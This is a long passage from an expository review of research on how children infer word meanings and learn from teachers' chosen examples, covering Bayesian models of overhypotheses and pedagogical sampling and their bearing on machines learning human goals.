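Children learn their first words without a bias toward matching new words to new objects. In Halberda's *The development of a word learning strategy* (2003), infants saw a familiar object, such as a car, next to a new one and heard a new word. The 17-month-olds looked more at the new object, the 16-month-olds showed no preference, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar one. Choosing the right object is also easier than remembering its name. Horst and Samuelson found in 2008 that 2-year-olds who had just chosen correctly did poorly when asked for the same object five minutes later.

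Mutual exclusivity misleads children when a thing has several names. Max is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, but the bias would lead a child who already calls him a dog to resist the other two words. *Constraint on word‐learning constraints* argues that children must suspend this bias to learn nested categories. Two-year-olds can do so when the task is easy. Liittschwager and Markman (1994) found that 24-month-olds learned a second name for an object as readily as a first, but struggled when learning two new words at once.

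In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments on the size principle, the puppet spoke a foreign language, and Au and Glusman (1990) found that children accept two names for one object if the names come from different languages. The children who learned "fep" for three terriers may therefore have had an easier task than a child who knows "dog" and hears "terrier" from a parent.

### A rule about words or an inference about the speaker

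Markman and Wachtel treat mutual exclusivity as an expectation about vocabulary. Diesendruck and Markson (2001) explained the same choices as an inference about the speaker. Suppose a child sees a ball and a whisk, and an adult asks for "the dax". If the adult had wanted the ball, she would have said "ball", a word that she and the child both know. She said something else, so she probably wants the whisk.

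The two accounts make different predictions when the speaker does not know the word familiar to the child. A child who follows a rule about vocabulary should still avoid giving the ball a second name, but a child who reasons about the speaker has no reason to avoid it, because someone who does not know the word "ball" might well call it something else. Diesendruck and Markson found that children's interpretation of a request did depend on what they and the speaker both knew. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016) found that children who heard only recordings of the speakers failed to accept two names for one thing, and concluded that children need information from the interaction to relax the one-name rule.

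Other evidence suggests that social reasoning is not essential. The meta-analysis by Lewis and colleagues includes children with autism, Down syndrome, hearing loss and language delays. As a group, they also chose the unnamed object, though less strongly than other children of the same age. Autism can impair reasoning about other people's intentions, so if autistic children succeed, the task may not require it. A border collie called Rico did something similar in an experiment by Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004). When he heard an unfamiliar name, he fetched the only new toy among eight in 7 of 10 sessions. Both children and dogs may just be drawn to new things. Markman, Wasow and Hansen (2003) tested this in children by removing the new object. They told children to "find the press" when the only object in view was a familiar one, such as a bottle, next to a bucket. These children searched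 longer than those told to find the bottle, which an attraction to new things cannot explain. Both other accounts predict this result, so it does not decide between them.

The two explanations are compatible, and children may start with one and add the other. The inference about the speaker offers more to a machine that has to learn goals, because it applies directly to goals, while the rule that each object has one name has no obvious counterpart there. For example, an employee who hears "tidy up the figures" can reason that a manager who wanted a shorter report would have asked for one.

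### Things of the same kind

Young children often group things that belong together in everyday life. In *Children's Sensitivity to Constraints on Word Meaning*, Markman and Hutchinson (1984) showed 2- and 3-year-olds two different dogs and some dog food. The children tended to put a dog with the food, but they were more likely to pick the two dogs if the experimenter called one of them by an unfamiliar name. Backscheider and Markman later found the same shift in children as young as 18 months. The children watched someone repeatedly seat a doll in a chair. Those who heard "see the bif" then chose another object of the same kind, while those who heard "see this" matched the doll with the chair.

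Markman's taxonomic assumption is that a new word covers things of one kind, not things that merely occur together. It rules out "dogs and their food" as a meaning, but it gives the wrong answer for proper names, since "Max" does not cover any other dog. It also leaves open how broad the kind is, though the size principle can help with that. And it does not help a child who is seeing a whisk for the first time work out what other whisks will look like.

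### Things of the same shape

Landau, Smith and Jones addressed this last problem in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988). They named an unfamiliar object and asked 2- and 3-year-olds which other objects had the same name. The children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even if they differed in size or texture. They did not favour shape as systematically when judging which objects were alike without a name. The shape bias rules out meanings such as "all red things" or "all woolly things", and it works well for cups, chairs and spoons.

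Extending a new word by shape would fail for sand, milk or wood, because their shape doesn't indicate what they are. Children seem to know this early. In experiments from Soja's doctoral thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, 2-year-olds heard a new name for a non-solid substance and then chose another sample of the same substance, ignoring its shape. Smith, Jones and Landau note that children attend to texture or colour as well as shape when an object has eyes, and rely less on shape when the new word is used as an adjective or as a noun like "water".

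Children also rely less on shape when extending a name if something else explains why two objects share that shape. Truxaw and colleagues (2006) describe experiments by Diesendruck and others that found this when one object had the same shape as another because its function was to contain the other. The reasoning resembles that behind the suspicious coincidence of the three Dalmatians. A shared shape is good evidence of a shared kind only if the match would otherwise be surprising.

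### Learning what categories are like

Children's preference for shape changes with whether an object is solid or has eyes, and with the grammar used to name it, so they seem to have learned it from the words around them. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, point out that the first 300 or so nouns children learn mostly name artefacts that adults group by shape. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner can use Bayes' rule to go from facts about familiar categories, such as that balls are round, to expectations about a category it has never met.

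In an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, you empty several bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and the others only white ones. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You could normally infer little from one marble, but you will expect the rest of that bag to be black too, because you have learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds a single colour. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis, because it determines which hypotheses about the new bag you take seriously.

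The model represents this knowledge at three levels. At the lowest level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. At the second level, β is the average proportion of black marbles across all the bags, and α measures how mixed the individual bags are. If α is close to zero, almost every bag has a single colour, and if α is large, every bag has roughly the same mixture as the whole collection. The third level holds the learner's initial expectations about α and β, which the modellers fix in advance.

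In mathematical terms, the model draws each bag's proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over possible mixtures, with parameters α and β. If the first marble from a new bag is black, the probability that the next one is black too is:

$$p(\text{black again}) = \frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}$$

The result is the same as if you had already drawn α marbles in the average mixture before drawing the real one. When α is small, the prediction depends mostly on the real marble. If half of all marbles are black, the formula gives 95% for α = 0.1, 75% for α = 1 and 55% for α = 10.

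The learner infers α the same way it infers a word's meaning, by comparing how probable the observations are under each possible value. Suppose you draw two marbles from a bag and they match. The chance of a match is 95% if α is 0.1 and 55% if α is 10, so a match favours 0.1 by a factor of 1.75. One matching pair from each of ten bags favours it by a factor of about 270. After 10 bags of black marbles and 10 of white, Kemp and colleagues' model gave a 99% probability that the next marble from a new bag would match the first. A version that could not learn about bags in general gave 75%.

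How the examples are spread over the bags matters a great deal. The table compares α = 0.1 with α = 1 after 64 marbles, half of them black, are drawn from bags that each yield only one colour. The comparison is for a learner who already knows that half of all marbles are black, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| 64 marbles drawn as | Odds in favour of α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 32 from each of 2 bags | 17 to 1 |
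| 8 from each of 8 bags | 650 to 1 |
| 4 from each of 16 bags | 3,900 to 1 |
| 2 from each of 32 bags | 2,200 to 1 |
| 1 from each of 64 bags | 1 to 1 |

You can't learn whether a bag is mixed from a single marble. You learn the most from the second marble and less from each further one, so it is better to spread the draws over many bags, with a few marbles from each. Four marbles per bag work better than two in this simplified comparison. But in Kemp and colleagues' full simulation, where the learner considers every value of α and also has to learn β, two examples from each of as many categories as possible worked best. The learner can be surer about categories in general than about any one of them, for instance after seeing pairs from 32 bags, most of them mixed.

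The marble model extends to words if each named category is a bag, each object is a marble, and every feature has its own α and β. A child who has met several cups, balls and spoons will learn that α is low for shape and high for colour. When the child hears the name of a single whisk, the low α for shape implies that other whisks will have the same shape, and the high α for colour implies that they may be any colour. The model can apply this to shapes that never appeared in training, but only because the modellers allowed for more shapes than the training objects showed. They also specified which features to track, so the model starts with the concept of shape and learns that shape matters.

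Adults reason in this way about people as well as objects. Nisbett and colleagues (1983) asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unknown tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese. They often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight.

To account for exceptions to the shape bias, Kemp and colleagues had the model sort categories into groups, each with its own α and β, without specifying the number of groups in advance. They trained it on two categories of solid objects, whose members matched in shape, and two categories of non-solid substances, whose members matched in material. From these eight examples, the model inferred that there were two groups and extended new names by shape for solids and by material for substances.

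A learner still needs some initial bias, as Ebtekar and colleagues proved, and the third level of the model stays fixed. Kemp and colleagues reply that the exact setting of that level hardly affects the model's predictions, and that theorists can keep adding levels until what remains is simple enough to be innate. So the initial bias can be much weaker and more general than a preference for shape.

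### Training toddlers to expect shape

If children learn the shape bias from the categories they encounter, teaching them suitable categories should produce it early. Smith and colleagues tested this with 16 children aged 17 months, too young to extend names by shape consistently. Eight of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four invented names, such as "zup". Each name applied to two objects that shared only their shape. Parent, child and experimenter played with each pair for five minutes while the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter showed an object of a different shape, said it was not a zup, and put it away. The other eight children had no training.

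In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a zup and asked the child to find another among three new objects. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The more important test, a week later, used new names for objects unlike any in the training. A second experiment trained 24 more children, divided into three groups of eight. One group repeated the original training. The second played with the same objects but never heard names for them. The third heard names for pairs that shared a colour or a texture. A child who guessed would choose the object with the matching shape 33% of the time.

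| Training | Choices that fit the trained categories | Choices by shape for new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Names for shape categories (first experiment) | 88% | 70% |
| None (first experiment) | 36% | 34% |
| Names for shape categories (second experiment) | 66% | 65% |
| Shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for colour and texture categories | 67% | 34% |

All the trained groups learned the specific categories, but only the children who had heard names for shape categories expected a new name to apply to objects of the same shape. The training also seemed to help children learn object names at home. According to parents' checklists, the trained children in the first experiment gained an average of 41 object names over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

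A gain of that size from eight objects is surprising, and each group had only eight children. Parents in the first experiment also knew whether their child was being trained, so they may have taught more names at home or noticed more of them. The second experiment reduces this worry, because all the parents came to the laboratory every week. Children who had learned names for shape categories again gained object names faster, pulling ahead of the colour and texture group by the fifth session and of the group without names by the seventh. The experimenter's counterexamples may also have contributed, since children elsewhere are seldom shown so clearly what a word does not cover.

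The children who heard no names did not learn the shape bias, although Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that they should have if they understood which objects formed a category. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, and may have learned only to notice the shape of those particular objects. The result also fits Smith and colleagues' view that children learn to attend to shape specifically when they hear names.

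Smith and colleagues expect that training could teach toddlers other biases too, but that it would speed up learning outside the laboratory only if real words followed the same pattern. A learned bias can therefore mislead, just as an innate one can, if later categories differ from the earlier ones. The same would hold for inferring goals. Someone who has had several managers who cared about a report's argument and not its layout can sensibly imitate a single example by following its argument and ignoring its layout, but this habit would mislead them at a design studio where layout matters.

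### Do neural networks acquire these biases?

Some networks do acquire a shape bias. Colunga and Smith (2005) built a small one that learned to extend names by shape for solid things and by material for non-solid ones. Feinman and Lake (2018) found that simple networks can acquire a shape bias from only three or four examples, and that they then learn faster, much as children do. Two experiments from 2026 had less human-like results.

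*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) reports training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sentences about 32 kinds of invented object. In "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", the word "mundi" gives the shape and appears in every description of a blicket, while the words for colour and texture vary. The data contained enough information to learn the overhypothesis, since Kemp and colleagues' model inferred an α of 0.005 from it, compared with 0.78 when Cacioli scrambled the pattern. In the main test, the networks had to choose between the right shape word for a noun and a wrong one. They were always correct for nouns from their training, but only 51 to 52% of the time for new nouns, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that the networks had memorized examples without forming the overhypothesis.

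The main test cannot support that conclusion. It required the network to identify the particular shape of an object it had been given no text about. Someone who knows that all blickets share a shape, and that the same is true of every other category, still cannot tell what shape a "zull" has. A perfect learner would also have scored 50%. For the same reason, the lack of improvement from the smallest network (3.4 million parameters) to the largest (25.6 million) is no evidence that larger networks would fail.

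Another of Cacioli's tests is closer to the one the toddlers took. The network read one sentence about a zull, then had to complete another. The correct shape word's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the second sentence was about a different new noun, so the network had learned nothing specific about zulls. It may have had no overhypothesis. Or, unlike a toddler, who can hear that "zup" and "veet" are different words, it may have barely been able to tell the new nouns apart, because training had never adjusted its internal representations of them, and these were almost identical.

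Training data in which shape defined some categories and texture defined others gave stronger evidence that the networks took a shortcut. For the texture categories, the networks were 98 to 100% correct when the test sentence followed a familiar template, but only 14 to 24% correct when the noun appeared without it. They had apparently learned which sort of word follows which sentence pattern, not what defines each kind of object. Cacioli acknowledges that such repetitive sentences may encourage this, and that networks trained on more varied text might behave differently. Cacioli also cites Lake and Baroni (2023), who trained transformers on many small learning tasks instead of one large body of text and found that they developed human-like biases, including mutual exclusivity.

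The other experiment, reported in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026), used pictures to teach the same new categories to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to an image-recognition network. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. The learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then picked out new members. The table gives the proportion correct when the objects in a pair were easy to compare, where chance is 0.5.

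| Defining feature | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With one labelled pair, shape was easy for the children and hardest for the network, and the reverse was true for size. When the objects were harder to compare, the children still scored 0.79 or better on shape, while the network stayed near 0.60 however many labels it got. The children and the network had different biases, though both saw examples that fitted the category.

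The comparison between the children and the network is uneven. For unlabelled pairs, the experimenter told the children only to look, but the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects were of the same kind. The children's score was the number of category members they identified out of six, while the network's score was based on its judgments of every image. The children also had years of experience with words. The experiment therefore shows which biases each learner started with, but provides little evidence about whether a network could acquire the children's biases from similar experience.

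Neither experiment looked at goals or tested a large language model, whose training text covers far more categories than any child has encountered. The experiments therefore don't show whether such a model has useful overhypotheses about words. Developers can try to supply expectations about goals directly, for example by training a model on documents that describe them. If they want a model to learn such expectations from examples instead, Kemp and colleagues' calculations suggest covering many goals with a few examples each. Two demonstrations of each of 32 goals should teach an ideal learner much more about what people's goals have in common than 32 demonstrations of each of two goals.

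## Learning from examples that a teacher chose

The size principle assumes a speaker who picks examples at random from the things a word covers. People who teach usually choose more helpful examples. A parent explaining "animal" would sooner point at a Dalmatian, a toucan and a bee than at three Dalmatians, even though those are animals too. A learner who expects this kind of help can conclude more from the same examples, but only by considering how the teacher chose them.

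### Who picked the examples

In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), adults and children learned names for new kinds of objects. When a teacher who knew the word chose the examples, learners applied the word only to the objects most similar to them. When learners chose the examples themselves, they applied it more broadly. Lewis and Frank repeated the comparison in five experiments in 2016, four of them online. Together, their results confirmed the effect, but it was smaller than in the original study.

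Infants also seem to notice how someone picks examples. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested 130 infants with an average age of 15 months. Each infant saw a box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out one to three blue balls and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

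| What the infant saw | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball | Likelihood ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue balls from a box that was ¾ blue | 80% | 0.59 |
| 1 blue ball from a box that was ¼ blue | 82% | 0.40 |
| 2 blue balls from a box that was ¼ blue | 47% | 0.12 |
| 3 blue balls from a box that was ¼ blue | 33% and 38% (two groups) | 0.03 |
| 3 blue balls shaken out of a box that was ¼ blue | 76% | 1.00 |

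The last column gives the probability of drawing those blue balls if every ball squeaks, divided by the probability if only the blue ones do. For example, if every ball squeaks, the chance of drawing three blue balls from the box that is a quarter blue is about 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, whether the experimenter draws at random or looks for squeaky balls. If only the blue balls squeak, the chance is still 1/64 when she draws at random, but it is 1 when she looks for squeaky balls. An infant who finds both ways of drawing equally likely should average the two, which gives about 0.51. Dividing 1/64 by 0.51 gives 0.03, so the infant should doubt that the yellow ball squeaks.

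When the experimenter turned the box over and shook the balls out, she was clearly not choosing them. The chance of getting three blue balls is then 1/64 under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the blue balls are no evidence about the yellow one. Twice as many infants squeezed the yellow ball as when she had reached in and taken the same three blue balls.

The model's close fit is weak evidence for its details. *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) counts more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models of this experiment, each with a different set of hypotheses. The difference in infants' behavior between reaching in and shaking the box does not depend on any of these models, but it shows only that infants distinguish deliberate from accidental choices. Gweon and colleagues acknowledge that infants would behave in much the same way here whether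 they thought the experimenter was teaching or looking for squeaky balls.

### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give a mathematical account of what a learner should conclude from a helpful teacher's examples. The teacher knows the right hypothesis *h* and has to choose examples *d*. The learner sees *d* and has to infer *h*. A helpful teacher prefers examples that will lead the learner to believe *h*:

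$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \left(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\right)^{\alpha}$$

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the better examples. (It has nothing to do with the α that measured how mixed the bags of marbles were.) The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\, P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\, P(h')}$$

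Shafto and colleagues call this way of choosing examples pedagogical sampling. Each equation depends on the other, because the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude and the learner has to predict what the teacher will choose. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the answers reach a fixed point, where they stop changing.

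Suppose a teacher can illustrate a word with a picture of a Dalmatian, a poodle or a cat. The word means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", with equal prior probabilities, and α is 1. If the teacher picks at random from the pictures that fit the word, the probability of showing the Dalmatian is 1 if the word means "Dalmatian", 1/2 if it means "dog" and 1/3 if it means "animal". A learner who sees the Dalmatian therefore gives "Dalmatian" a probability of 55%, "dog" 27% and "animal" 18%. A learner who sees the poodle gives "dog" 60% and "animal" 40%.

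A teacher who wants to convey "dog" can show the Dalmatian or the poodle. The Dalmatian would leave the learner 27% sure of the right meaning, and the poodle 60% sure. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these probabilities will show the poodle 69% of the time. A learner who expects this will take the Dalmatian as stronger evidence for "Dalmatian", since a teacher of "dog" would probably have shown the poodle. Further rounds of this reasoning strengthen both the teacher's preference for the poodle and the learner's inference from the Dalmatian.

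| Rounds of anticipation | Chance that a teacher of "dog" shows the poodle | Learner's confidence in "Dalmatian" after seeing the Dalmatian |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 69% | 70% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 82% |
| Fixed point | 100% | 100% |

At the fixed point, one picture is enough to teach any of the three meanings. Under strong sampling, a learner would need many pictures of Dalmatians to become as confident.

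The answer changes if the learner expects basic-level names. With the priors used earlier for the word "fep" (0.2 for "Dalmatian", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "animal"), a learner who sees the Dalmatian is evenly divided between "Dalmatian" and "dog" at the end of the process. A teacher of "dog" can still show a Dalmatian sometimes, because the learner already leans towards "dog". So the model fits the finding that adults who have seen a single Dalmatian usually extend the word to other dogs.

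The value of α matters most in the early rounds. If α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to show any picture that fits, which is strong sampling. If α is 1, the teacher chooses in proportion to the learner's confidence, as above. If α is 2, the first round already raises the chance of the poodle to 83%, and this chance approaches 100% as α approaches infinity. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 in all their predictions. They point out that always choosing the best example is ideal only for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner thinks. A teacher with a milder preference is less likely to go wrong if the learner's assumptions differ from what the teacher expected.

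The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the only pictures are of a poodle and a beagle, and the word means either "dog" or "animal". Both pictures fit both meanings, but a teacher and a learner could share a private convention in which the poodle stands for "dog" and the beagle for "animal". Each would be right to follow it as long as the other did. The opposite convention would work equally well. Which solution they reach depends on the starting distribution, meaning the choices the learner expects before any anticipation begins. If the learner expects random choices, each picture starts out equally likely under each meaning, and further reasoning doesn't break the tie. The learner then cannot tell "dog" from "animal", which seems right for people who have never agreed on a code.

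Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling for this reason. They use strong sampling if the teacher can show only examples of the concept, and weak sampling if the teacher can also show non-examples. So besides wanting to cooperate, the teacher and the learner have to consider the same hypotheses, hold similar priors and start from the same idea of what an unhelpful choice would look like. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through the rounds in their heads, since a simpler mental process could reach the same result.

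### Why opposite corners teach a rectangle

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board. The teacher marks points, and the learner sees whether each point is inside or outside the rectangle and then has to draw it.

The version used for the calculations has a 6-by-6 grid as its board, and the rectangle can be anything from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 squares, which gives 196 possibilities. Suppose the teacher has in mind a 3-by-3 rectangle one square away from the left and bottom edges of the board. Two marks inside it leave the following number of rectangles that fit:

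| The two marked squares | Rectangles that still fit | Chance of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite corners | 25 | 4.0% |
| Two corners on the same side | 40 | 2.5% |
| The centre and a square next to it | 80 | 1.3% |

The percentages are for a learner who thinks somebody marked the squares at random and then labelled them. Even with this learner, a teacher who chooses in proportion to the learner's confidence will favour a given pair of opposite corners over the centre and its neighbour by 3.2 to 1. A learner who expects this can infer that if the rectangle were larger than the area between the two marks, the teacher would probably have marked squares further apart. The learner's best guess is then the smallest rectangle that contains both marks, although 24 others fit.

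The same reasoning applies to marks outside the rectangle. A mark just beyond the edge rules out more of the larger rectangles than a mark far away, so a helpful teacher will put it close to the boundary. A learner who assumed the marks were random could be certain of the rectangle only after seeing six particular marks, four just outside its sides and two inside it in opposite corners. If the marks were random, it could take a very long time for all six to appear.

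A manager can use the same method to teach an employee which reports are acceptable. A short informal report and a long formal one show the permitted range far better than two average ones, as long as the employee realises that the manager chose them to mark its limits.

### What people choose and conclude

Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play the game. In the teaching task, 18 of them saw rectangles and marked two points for each to help an imaginary learner. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners. Of the points they placed outside, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Random choice would have spread the points evenly.

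These 18 students then switched roles and drew rectangles from marked points. Another 26 students only drew rectangles, and both groups believed that a teacher had chosen the points. When they saw two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw it so that the points were near its corners. The remaining 29 students chose two points themselves and then learned whether these were inside the rectangle. Their points were in its corners no more often than chance would predict.

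The comparison has a weakness, because the students who picked their own points also saw different points from the others. One result also went against the model. When one point was inside and one outside, only the students who had already been teachers put the inside point near a corner. Those who had not taught tended to do the opposite. There was a similar result in an experiment where people learned how the parts of a device affected one another. Students who had taught first showed all four effects that the model predicted, while those who had not taught showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out a teacher's choices takes a lot of effort, and that people who have recently taught can use their memory of teaching instead. If so, many learners will get less from a good teacher's examples than the model predicts.

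Another experiment compared examples chosen by a teacher with random ones. The concept was a "widget", a rectangle containing a line of variable length, and most of the lines were close to average length. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 people 27 widgets and asked them to choose three to teach somebody else. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one, whereas random sampling would most often produce three medium ones. The researchers then showed three widgets to each of 84 other people, who rated how likely further lines were to be widgets. Some saw examples that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. Independently of this, half were told that a teacher had chosen the examples and half that they were random.

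People who believed a teacher had chosen the examples generalized more narrowly, whether or not this was true. Strong sampling cannot explain the difference, since all the examples were widgets in either case, so it must come from what people expected a teacher to do. This is the clearest evidence that adults treat teaching differently from random sampling within the concept, and not only from sampling that ignores the concept.

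Children can also choose examples well. Shafto and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman (2010) in which six-year-olds had to teach someone a fact about dogs. The children preferred showing a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie to showing three Dalmatians. A teacher following the model would make the same choice, which avoids the suspicious coincidence that would make a learner think the fact was only about Dalmatians.

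A more recent study, *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found limits to the pedagogical model. In it, 151 people made necklaces of ten orange and green beads. Each necklace had to contain three short patterns that a learner would then try to identify. The model predicted people's choices better than strong sampling did. It favoured necklaces with few other patterns, and these necklaces tended to be simple. People's necklaces were simpler still, and the three patterns often appeared one after another from left to right. Adding a preference for this order improved the model's predictions.

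When 295 other people tried to find the patterns, they did best with necklaces made by people, next best with the model's and worst with random ones. The model apparently left out something that the human teachers knew about how people read a row of beads. Even so, learners found only about one of the three patterns on average. They did slightly worse than a simulated learner that treated each necklace as a random choice among those that fitted. The evidence that people choose helpful examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that learners make full use of them.

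### What a demonstration implies about everything else

If a good teacher shows everything that matters, whatever the teacher leaves out probably doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether preschoolers draw this conclusion. The toy they built from coloured pipes did four things. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made it squeak, pressing a hidden button lit it up, touching a pad played notes, and one of its tubes showed viewers a reversed reflection of themselves.

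In the first experiment, 85 children aged four and five saw the toy in one of four ways. In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, made it squeak twice and said that this was how it worked. In the interrupted condition, she did the same but then remembered she had to go and write something down. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. In the baseline condition, she only drew attention to the toy. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked.

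| | Teaching | Interrupted | Naive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The experimenter had told them to explore, so they were not just following instructions. Seeing the squeaker was not enough to limit their exploration, because the children in the interrupted condition had seen the same demonstration and heard the same words. The main difference was that the interrupted teacher might have gone on to show more.

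A small calculation shows why the taught children's conclusion was sensible. Suppose the toy either only squeaks or also lights up, and a child finds both equally likely. The teacher can show the squeak alone or everything the toy does. A child who doesn't expect the teacher to choose helpfully would be 50% sure of a light after seeing only the squeak, and 100% sure after seeing both. With α at 1, the teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how sure it would leave this child of the truth, so a teacher whose toy has a light shows only the squeak a third of the time. A teacher whose toy has no light always shows only the squeak. A child who expects this and sees only the squeak should therefore be 75% sure that there is no light. If the teacher and child each take the other's reasoning into account again, this rises to 83% after one more round and 88% after two, and further rounds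 bring it closer to 100%.

The children were wrong about this toy because the experimenter had withheld three of its functions. With an honest teacher who knew the toy well, they would have saved time by not searching for functions that didn't exist. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that teaching helps children learn what the teacher knows but makes them less likely to discover anything else. Whether teaching is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the child is to find out more alone. They suggest that teachers could sometimes let children explore before instructing them.

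Their second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether a lesson affects only the child being taught. The experimenter taught some children directly, while others overheard her teach another child or their own parent. The rest watched her make the toy squeak while she said to herself that she liked the sound. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard another child's lesson found 0.75. The average was 1.31 for those who overheard a parent's lesson and 1.00 for those who saw no lesson.

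Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a good teacher adapts the examples to the pupil's prior beliefs. A lesson meant for another child should therefore also be complete for the child who overhears it, but a lesson for an adult might leave out things that adults know or don't care about. The researchers admit that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although these children learned about the squeaker just as well as the others. The experiment had only 16 children per condition, and the main analysis pooled the first two conditions and compared them with the last two, also pooled. It is therefore uncertain whether overhearing another child's lesson has the same effect as receiving one.

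The condition in which the experimenter amused herself separates acting from teaching. Someone who likes the squeaking has no reason to show the light, so the learner can infer nothing from her leaving it out. In other cases, ordinary action is informative, but less so than teaching. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank describe a man called Bob, who presses two buttons at once and turns on a light. The light might need the left button, the right button or both. If Bob knows how the box works and only wants the light on, he has to press both buttons when both are necessary, but when one is enough he can press either that one or both. If he picks at random among the actions that work, seeing him press both raises the probability that both are necessary from a third to a half. If he is teaching, the probability rises much further, because pressing both when one is enough would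 confuse the learner.

Later work suggests that instruction does not always narrow children's exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports an experiment with another toy that had four functions. Instruction about one function led preschoolers to spend longer on it, but they tried fewer other actions only if the experimenter had also demonstrated it. This fits the explanation above, since a teacher who demonstrates nothing hasn't chosen what to leave out.

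### Discounting a poor teacher

What a learner can infer from an omission depends on the teacher's knowledge and willingness to help. In the example of the light, suppose the teacher knows only about the squeak. They would show the squeak alone whether or not there was a light, so the omission is no evidence and the child should stay at 50%. Now suppose the teacher knows everything but doesn't care, and shows the squeak alone half the time when there is a light. The chance that there is no light is then 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%, so the omission is only weak evidence. The children in the naive and interrupted conditions kept exploring, which is consistent with this reasoning.

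Learners can also work backwards from the examples to the teacher. Shafto and colleagues suggest treating α as something to infer, so that a learner who later discovers an omission lowers their estimate of how helpful the teacher is. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues developed this idea in *Not by number alone*. In their model, a teacher who knows a set of functions *f* chooses demonstrations *d* according to

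$$p(d \mid f, \alpha) \propto e^{\alpha U(d) - C(d)}$$

Here *U* is how useful the demonstrations are to the learner and *C* is the effort they take, which Bass and colleagues measure by the number of demonstrations. A teacher with an α of 0 cares only about saving effort. An observer who knows what the teacher knew can use Bayes' rule to estimate α from what the teacher showed.

They tested the model on 1,024 adults, who read a cartoon about a device with four buttons. Two buttons had useful functions, reporting the time and the weather, and the other two made the device beep or say hello. One character discovered some or all of the functions and then showed some or all of those to another character. Participants rated the first character's teaching on a seven-point scale. Ratings rose by about 1.1 points for each function he showed and fell by 0.3 points for each function he knew. They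 were also higher when he showed the useful ones. So participants partly excused a teacher who left something out because he didn't know about it, though a teacher who knew and showed one function still scored lower than one who knew and showed two.

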